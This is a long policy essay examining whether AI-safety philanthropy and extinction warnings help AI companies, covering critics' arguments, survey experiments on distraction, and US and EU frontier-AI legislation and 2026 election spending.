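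Torres, a former longtermist, describes these movements as one overlapping community that hopes people will become digital, live forever and settle space. In this account, accelerationists and "doomers" want much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the 2024 paper traces the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics. The paper also accuses the movement of using the language of safety to evade accountability.

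Where an idea came from is weak evidence of what a grant does. A donor who held every belief on Torres's list could still pay for a sound test of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons. Gebru's remarks about money are more relevant. She told the audience that Anthropic "got hundreds of millions of dollars from Effective Altruism". That is about right if it includes the $500 million from FTX, though FTX spent that money on shares rather than donating it.

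### Blaming executives and blaming donors

Other versions of the charge don't involve donors. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. Even a sincere critic can spread a company's boasts by taking them at face value. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the word to AI and contrasts "wishful worries" about a mythical technology with the "actual agonies" that real products cause. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that academics who decry the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention instead.

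Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at Gebru's institute, blame the companies. In *The AI Con* (2025), they begin with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their p(doom), meaning their estimate of the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call this language a "ruse" that leaves people in awe of the technology and too distracted to see the harm it does every day. One of their examples is Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to footage of a car thief.

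Together, these critics describe three ways a warning could help a company. It could advertise the product by making it seem immensely powerful, draw attention away from harms the product already causes, or make the leading companies look like the only ones who can be trusted to build the technology.

Most of the recent complaints are about executives. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who responded to bad news by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives respond by talking about future disasters. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Newport, in *Dear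 AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling" and urges the companies to explain and justify their products as other consumer businesses do.

Some critics do accuse the donors. UnHerd argues that the largest sponsor of the idea that world-changing AI is close is groups aligned with effective altruism, not the companies' marketing departments. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2026), policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal said that effective altruists were putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and that this made it easier for progressives to see them as allies.

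Evidence against executives doesn't automatically count against donors. If Sam Altman exaggerated a danger to attract investors, that would not explain why Moskovitz funds research on it. But at least one famous warning involved both executives and donors. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement about six months after receiving its grant from Open Philanthropy, though Kayser-Bril writes as if the executives had published it themselves. If the statement worked as an advertisement, safety philanthropy helped to pay for it, whatever anyone intended.

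### Do warnings sell AI?

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked the idea by collecting what technology executives had said about extinction. He reasoned that if the fear served the people who had profited most from AI, they should be spreading it. In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, he reports that only one current leader of a very large technology company, Elon Musk, had explicitly called AI an existential threat to humanity.

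The others mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a reporter that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Lovely also cites a book in which Cade Metz recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, partly because lawmakers might come to think companies like Facebook were dangerous. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China have also found many users without warning that their models might end the world.

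Lovely's survey makes an industry-wide conspiracy look unlikely, but it is less informative about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with ties to the donors. Microsoft and Meta had huge businesses before ChatGPT and could sell AI as an improvement to products that people already used. A start-up that needs billions of dollars for a product it hasn't built yet has more reason to impress investors with how powerful the product will be. In a comment, one of Lovely's readers quoted a paper on open-source AI to make a similar point, that Microsoft gained both when GitHub, which it owns, defended open-source software and when its partner OpenAI argued that the most powerful models were too dangerous to release openly.

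Lovely's answer for the start-ups is that their leaders became more optimistic as their companies grew. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Dario Amodei published 14,000 words in October 2024 on how well things could go. Anthropic was raising a lot of money at the time, so if predicting doom attracted investors, he had a reason to do that instead.

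But by September 2026 both men were issuing warnings again, two months before Anthropic listed its shares at a record valuation. This could mean that warnings do help to sell shares, or that the models had become more dangerous and their makers had noticed. Two chief executives and a few dates are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. A better test would compare each company's monthly count of warnings with the timing of its funding rounds, allowing for new models and news of accidents.

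Defenders of the donors also point out that the worry is older than the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped start the field, was warning about superhuman AI before DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading laboratories, opened in 2010. Companies therefore did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, but they could still have used it. While co-founding OpenAI in 2015, Altman said publicly that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

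OpenAI's treatment of its own staff is also hard to reconcile with the advertising claim. In 2024 whistleblowers filed a complaint alleging that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. A company that profited from every warning would have little reason to do that. OpenAI might still want to choose which warnings reach the public, since an employee's account of a skipped safety test would harm it much more than a vague remark about superintelligence.

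The argument most lacks evidence about buyers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while talk of extinction was spreading. They found no evidence that the talk caused the investment. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in that conclusion, but it is still the more plausible account because investors had just watched millions of people start using ChatGPT.

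No published study seems to have offered investors or corporate customers the same AI product with and without a warning about extinction. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Until someone does it, the advertising claim depends on a guess about psychology. A warning might persuade a bank that a model is clever, but it might also persuade the bank's lawyers that the model shouldn't have access to customer accounts.

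UnHerd's claim that donors outdo the marketing departments is also doubtful, at least for publicity aimed at ordinary people. The same article reports that companies including Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft pay influencers up to $600,000 to promote their products. A $600,000 payment would cover six months of the media budget that the Future of Life Institute advertises to creators.

Another problem with Bender and Hanna's argument is that it assumes the products are much weaker than the warnings imply. They finished writing in late 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. A warning can now be accurate and still help sales, in which case it is hardly a con. Some critics of the industry object to the argument for other reasons. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix accepts that there is plenty of hype but argues that dismissing talk of doom as advertising is "dangerously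 inadequate" for understanding what AI is doing to people.

### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about distraction. It reports the three online experiments that gave Sacks some support by showing that catastrophe stories raise concern. Their main purpose was to find out whether those stories also make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

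The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone. One group read five headlines about catastrophe, a second read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

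Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it by 0.18 points. The third study found a smaller increase of 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. In every group in that study, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

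In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this result had a p-value of 0.051, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. The third study repeated the question with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is small even if it is real.

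The experiments are also relevant to the advertising charge, because people who think AI could destroy the world presumably think it is powerful. Participants in the second study answered a question about how powerful they thought AI was, but the main article does not report the results.

Critics could accept all of this and still believe that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, because the experiments measured public opinion and much of the complaint is about institutions. A survey participant can give every harm the highest rating, but a Senate committee has limited days for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. A minister might care about biased software as much as before and still devote a summit to extinction. Reading five headlines in an online survey is also very different from meeting advocates every week, as an official might.

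Some safety groups have meanwhile concluded that talk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that everyday harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raised more concern than extinction did. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, so part of the safety movement is itself recommending more talk about present harms.

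### Hearings, summits and grants

The best example of distraction at an institution is the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions about risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers answered that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, acknowledges that the subject had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

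But policymakers had not dropped the other subjects. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the same week as the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction claim were true. Bender complained on the podcast that one of Schumer's nine Senate forums was entirely about doom, but the other eight were not.

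The same podcast episode contains a good counterexample, though it involves only one senator. Bernie Sanders seems to have made time for both existential risk and AI's effects on workers. Hanna was dismayed that he had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI and treated labour and data centres as asides. Maréchal shared her dismay, but she had been to a press conference that Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier. She said that apart from a few remarks about doom, he was "really on point" about what AI could do to workers.

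Lawmakers can also turn from an unlikely fear to a practical one while they are still drafting a law. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* describes how early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on the manipulation of whole populations when dealing with software that claims to read people's emotions. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to focus on harms the software was already causing.

The evidence on grants also suggests that warnings about extinction did not draw money away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute. Both grants were worth more per year than the ones Ford had made to the same groups in 2021. That November, ten American foundations said they would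 spend more than $200 million on present harms from AI. Safety donors are also unlikely to have given their money to AI ethics otherwise. Moskovitz and Tuna's largest cause is global health, so any money they withheld from AI safety would more probably have gone there.

Distraction is more likely to occur through careers. Safety donors have paid for many fellowships, and a talented graduate student who needs a salary may well take one. Some of those students would otherwise have studied bias or surveillance, though nobody appears to have counted them. Others would have taken jobs at AI companies.

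Swoboda and colleagues come to a similar view after breaking the argument into its premises. In their account, critics claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The critics must then show that these effects crowd out work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported, but they concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want the law to make companies clean their training data, while someone worried about catastrophe might think this does little good.

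Their evidence stops in 2024. The Trump administration has since resisted AI regulation in general, so federal rules on present harms may have stalled for reasons largely unrelated to concern about extinction. Outside government, concern about jobs and data centres has grown alongside concern about extinction.

### The only safe hands

Kayser-Bril's main argument is about trust. In early 2023, he writes, European politicians were working on rules against discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and these rules threatened AI companies' profits. Executives then began to warn about the end of civilisation. Their warnings made the existing problems look small and implied that only the people who had made the systems could control them. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, moments later,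 praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Kayser-Bril says that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's story, but it also fits a simpler one in which European leaders wanted lighter rules because they worried about falling behind the United States. He doubts that the executives agreed on a plan in secret, and thinks they more likely saw that the message worked and kept using it. His strongest evidence is that Musk and other executives signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on new language models and then did not pause. That is a good reason to distrust those executives, but a poor one to distrust the academics who signed the same letter, since they had no models to pause.

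Donors are more exposed to this complaint than to the other two, because some of them acted on the idea that careful people should build AI. Many people in safety philanthropy believed that someone was going to build very powerful AI and that it would be better if careful people did it first, which helps explain why some of them backed OpenAI and Anthropic early on. Donors who acted on that belief could have helped these companies without anyone faking a warning or fooling a customer.

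Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants much more work on AI safety, makes a related accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that the main effect of the campaign about doom has been to make AI companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be". He may be right about the early years, when a little money and a sense of mission could help a company a great deal. His claim is much harder to believe about Anthropic once it was worth $1.5 trillion, because by then it had billions of dollars in revenue from customers who were presumably paying for what its models could do.

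### Complaints from inside the movement

Hanna told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that doomers and boosters are often the same people. Her example was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. She said he works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024, the year before the scenario came out, and had been prepared to lose shares worth millions of dollars so that he could criticise it. He is a poor example of someone advertising his employer, but he does illustrate how often people move between the companies and their critics.

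Kokotajlo and critics on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with rationalists, think that many of the groups that depend on safety grants are too close to the AI companies and say too little about them. Holly Elmore goes further, accusing Coefficient Giving of withholding money from PauseAI US to serve Anthropic.

Berger has rejected suspicions of this kind, but his denial is about what the funder wants. Grantees can keep quiet without being asked, for example because they hope for a job at Anthropic or need early access to one of its models. This silence is difficult to measure because nobody publishes the criticism they decided to leave out. One could compare what people say about a company while they depend on safety grants with what they say after they leave the field.

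AI-ethics critics hear too much alarm and critics inside the movement hear too little, but both complaints could be true of the same nonprofit. It could warn loudly about AI in general and go easy on the particular company whose models it needs. If warnings do help to sell AI, that company would benefit from both.

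## Whom AI rules bind and which companies support them

Safety donors can restrict the AI industry or shelter its leaders only if their money eventually changes what companies must do. Accelerationists expect the resulting rules to hold the leading companies back, while critics from AI ethics expect the rules to keep competitors out. In October 2023, Deborah Raji and Mike Levine argued in Politico about competition, when two senators were proposing licences for companies that work on advanced AI.

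Raji feared that licensing would entrench a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the costs would fall on those same companies, and that start-ups would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and could stay outside the rules. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that many experts disagreed with him. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leaders.

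Raji and Levine seem to have had different kinds of small company in mind. Levine's point is that a start-up building a scheduling tool on someone else's model might never need a licence. A start-up that hopes to train a better model than OpenAI's would need one, probably while it was spending heavily and earning little. Rules can spare the first kind of company and still discourage the second, which is the only one of the two that threatens OpenAI.

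The two companies with ties to the donors also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Several people whose work Open Philanthropy funded sided with Altman. Jason Matheny of RAND recommended licensing to a House committee, and Paul Scharre, a researcher at a Washington think tank, recommended it in his own writing. It would be odd for experts working for Anthropic's benefit to promote a policy that one of its founders had publicly rejected.

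### Licences, thresholds and pauses

A licence is permission that a company needs before it trains or sells a model. Large companies can usually afford the lawyers and withstand the delay, and they may know the officials who decide. But a licensing agency could refuse OpenAI too, so licensing gives established companies some protection but also makes them depend on the government.

To apply a compute threshold, officials need a count of training operations. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Several American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶, so the model's developer could quadruple the data and still be just below it.

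Thresholds like this go out of date. LawAI, a legal research group, gave three reasons: developers get more from the same amount of computing, train small models on the outputs of stronger ones, and improve answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. LawAI still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other tests, to rules based only on the developer, provided officials could update the thresholds quickly.

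On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied separately to each model above that threshold would therefore not cover most of them. It could also burden a less efficient rival more, if that rival needed more computing to build an equally capable model.

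A rule can avoid much of this by covering any company that has trained even one such model. Anthropic would presumably still be covered, because Kaplan's statement is consistent with at least one Claude model being above the line. Under California's current law, training one model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, but the company must publish reports only with new releases that are themselves above the line.

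Revenue thresholds are easier to check and protect start-ups more directly, but a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing would fall below them. One solution is to count spending as well. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 and published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines development spending to include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how a company accounts for the money.

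A pause is harsher, and its effect on competition depends on which models it covers. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Other developers could have used that time to catch up with OpenAI. A ban on all new models would instead preserve the existing ranking of developers.

### California's two attempts

The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

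The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047 about two years after the centre's grant from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

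This episode supports part of the accelerationist charge, because a group that safety donors funded did try to impose binding duties on the industry. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that such duties favor large companies. Google and Meta opposed the bill, although they could afford audits more easily than almost any other company. They may have thought that the risk of lawsuits outweighed any protection from rivals, but in that case the bill would have left them worse off overall.

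Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires much less than his first. Its heavier duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also requires developers to report on new models and notify the state of serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require a licence or an outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

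Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz continued to object to states writing their own AI rules.

Dario Amodei has since said, while defending Anthropic from criticism, that the company played a key role in SB 53, at some political risk, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic already published a policy of the kind SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply. But its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, had published similar policies, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them.

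### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. As introduced, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing, according to the New York State Senate. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the rules by copying a large model into a smaller one. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

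New York legislators first passed a version that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the test based on computing costs with a $500 million revenue threshold and dropped the ban on release. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended law while calling for a national one. But a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz's founders later attacked Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors.

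The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models too. Any developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although some open-source models are exempt from part of this. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then also test the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as well, so developers can less reliably avoid these duties by training more efficiently. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

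OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, though Google warned that the rules could slow European AI. Meta refused to sign. The lower threshold probably also covers Mistral, a French company much smaller than the American leaders, so Raji's objection is stronger in Europe than in California.

There are few good public estimates of what these laws cost a company. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. Fixed costs therefore hurt small companies more, but only if the law covers those companies. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt most start-ups from the main duties, as Levine said they should.

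### Congress and the states

Federal politicians have mostly argued about preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Preemption returned in a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

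The draft's main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also opposed the draft's override of state AI laws. Roll Call reported that the group's Brendan Steinhauser praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said the draft did "not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards".

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the bill has a lower revenue threshold of $50 million and an upper one of $5 billion. Covered developers would have to register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, undergo an annual audit and report incidents. Licensed outside evaluators would assess the largest developers. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

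Obernolte's co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill would focus on "the handful of companies" at the front of the field, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A $50 million revenue threshold is low for that purpose, but the bill also has compute and spending thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that an under secretary could raise all of these thresholds, which would relieve smaller developers if the law covered too many of them. But raising the compute threshold would make it even easier for a leading company that trains efficiently to keep its models below it.

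The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. A spokesperson said the bill reflected "sensible policies" that Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

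Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

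The court would not have to defer to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

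The draft would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Anthropic's version would have gone further and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stronger rules would have needed another act of Congress.

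Evaluators could have certified themselves and taken payment from the companies they examined, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act proposes licensing evaluators. Safety donors already fund several evaluation groups, however, and a strict licence could protect those groups from new competitors, much as Raji feared a licence would protect OpenAI.

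Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety in the draft, though he credits it with better provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research. He also offers a more sympathetic explanation. The Trump administration had attacked Anthropic, which gave the company reason to fear a law that lets officials switch off its models. A court hearing protects against political abuse, but the delay could matter if a model were about to help someone release a pathogen.

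After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei conceded the company could have handled the draft better. Mowshowitz, who has often praised Anthropic, thought the original draft was not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have displaced so much state law.

Much of this looks like a company shaping regulation to serve itself, but none of the disputed provisions would keep a start-up out of the market. They would protect any frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google, from a government order. The draft is therefore better evidence of regulatory capture in general than of an attempt to exclude rivals.

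Hashim, who wrote one of the harshest criticisms of the bill, edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Encode had campaigned beside Anthropic for SB 53 a year earlier. If financial ties had made the whole safety movement obedient to Anthropic, it should have received the company's draft more favorably.

The main measures and the positions taken on them are below. Opposition to the federal proposals is mostly opposition to particular clauses.

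| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, liability | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode; Anthropic cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published plan, model reports, incident reports | Anthropic, Encode | Andreessen Horowitz; trade groups that include Google and Meta |
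| RAISE Act, New York (2025, later amended) | Similar to SB 53 | Published plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final deal | Andreessen Horowitz |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for the largest | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code | Meta refused to sign the code |
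| FRONTIER Act (proposed 2026) | Compute, spending and revenue thresholds, with revenue tiers at $50 million and $5 billion | Registration, audits, licensed evaluators, emergency suspension | Hashim and other safety advocates prefer it to Anthropic's draft | Safety advocates object to overriding state laws |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Frontier developers | Outside evaluations, incident reports; suspension only through a court | Anthropic | Encode; other safety advocates |

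### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their employees also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

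Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), and Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The restriction is weaker than it appears, because a group that receives millions for issue campaigns can save its other money for candidates.

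Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million by groups that favour regulation. The second figure includes populist groups funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so not all of it came from Anthropic's side. Other totals differ: Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a count of $79 million across 68 seats, and Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported $48 million on the safety side by mid-October, including individual donations. All of these totals suggest that supporters of regulation at least kept pace with the industry, which few people expected when Leading the Future launched with about $100 million in August 2025.

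The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation.

In the general election, Leading the Future mostly entered races for safe seats, and it lost all three of its competitive races. One was the Senate race in South Carolina, where its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, according to Stan. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, but its Democrats won, including Wiener, who is going to Congress. The populist groups Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost.

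These results are limited evidence of AI's effect on the election, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of those ten candidates were Republicans. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, acknowledges that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, even though 56 per cent of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The money's direct effect is even harder to identify, since both networks won mainly where their candidates were already likely to win.

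These sums are mostly separate from safety philanthropy. American charities may not support candidates, so an ordinary foundation grant cannot pay for an election advertisement. The spending is better evidence of what companies and their staff want. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him, while Brockman was paying to defeat him. Curi reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside the company.

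### Opposition from the industry, support from Anthropic

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped pay for a national campaign against strict state laws. If regulation of frontier models protected the whole industry, the largest companies should have wanted it. Opposition from Andreessen Horowitz is less informative, because the firm invests in many start-ups, which would suffer if rules favoured incumbents. We would therefore expect it to lobby against regulation if Raji were right. But Google and Meta are incumbents, so their opposition is hard to explain on her view.

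A company can oppose a law and later profit from it. Once rules are in force, the leading companies can hire compliance staff and lobby for details that suit them. OpenAI's warmer attitude to the final RAISE Act may be an early sign of this, or it may only reflect how much milder the act had become. Either way, the companies' behaviour gives little support to the claim that they wanted strict rules from the start.

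Anthropic has supported state AI laws that most of its competitors resisted. It might have done so because it expected those laws to hurt its rivals more, or because its founders believe what they say about catastrophic risk. Its support for SB 53 is consistent with both explanations, because the law placed little burden on Anthropic and roughly as little on OpenAI. A better test would be a rule that clearly burdened Anthropic more than its competitors. The closest case so far is the power to block a model, which a hostile administration might use against Anthropic first. Anthropic asked for a weaker rule in that case, which counts somewhat against pure altruism, though a sincere company might also distrust this particular administration.

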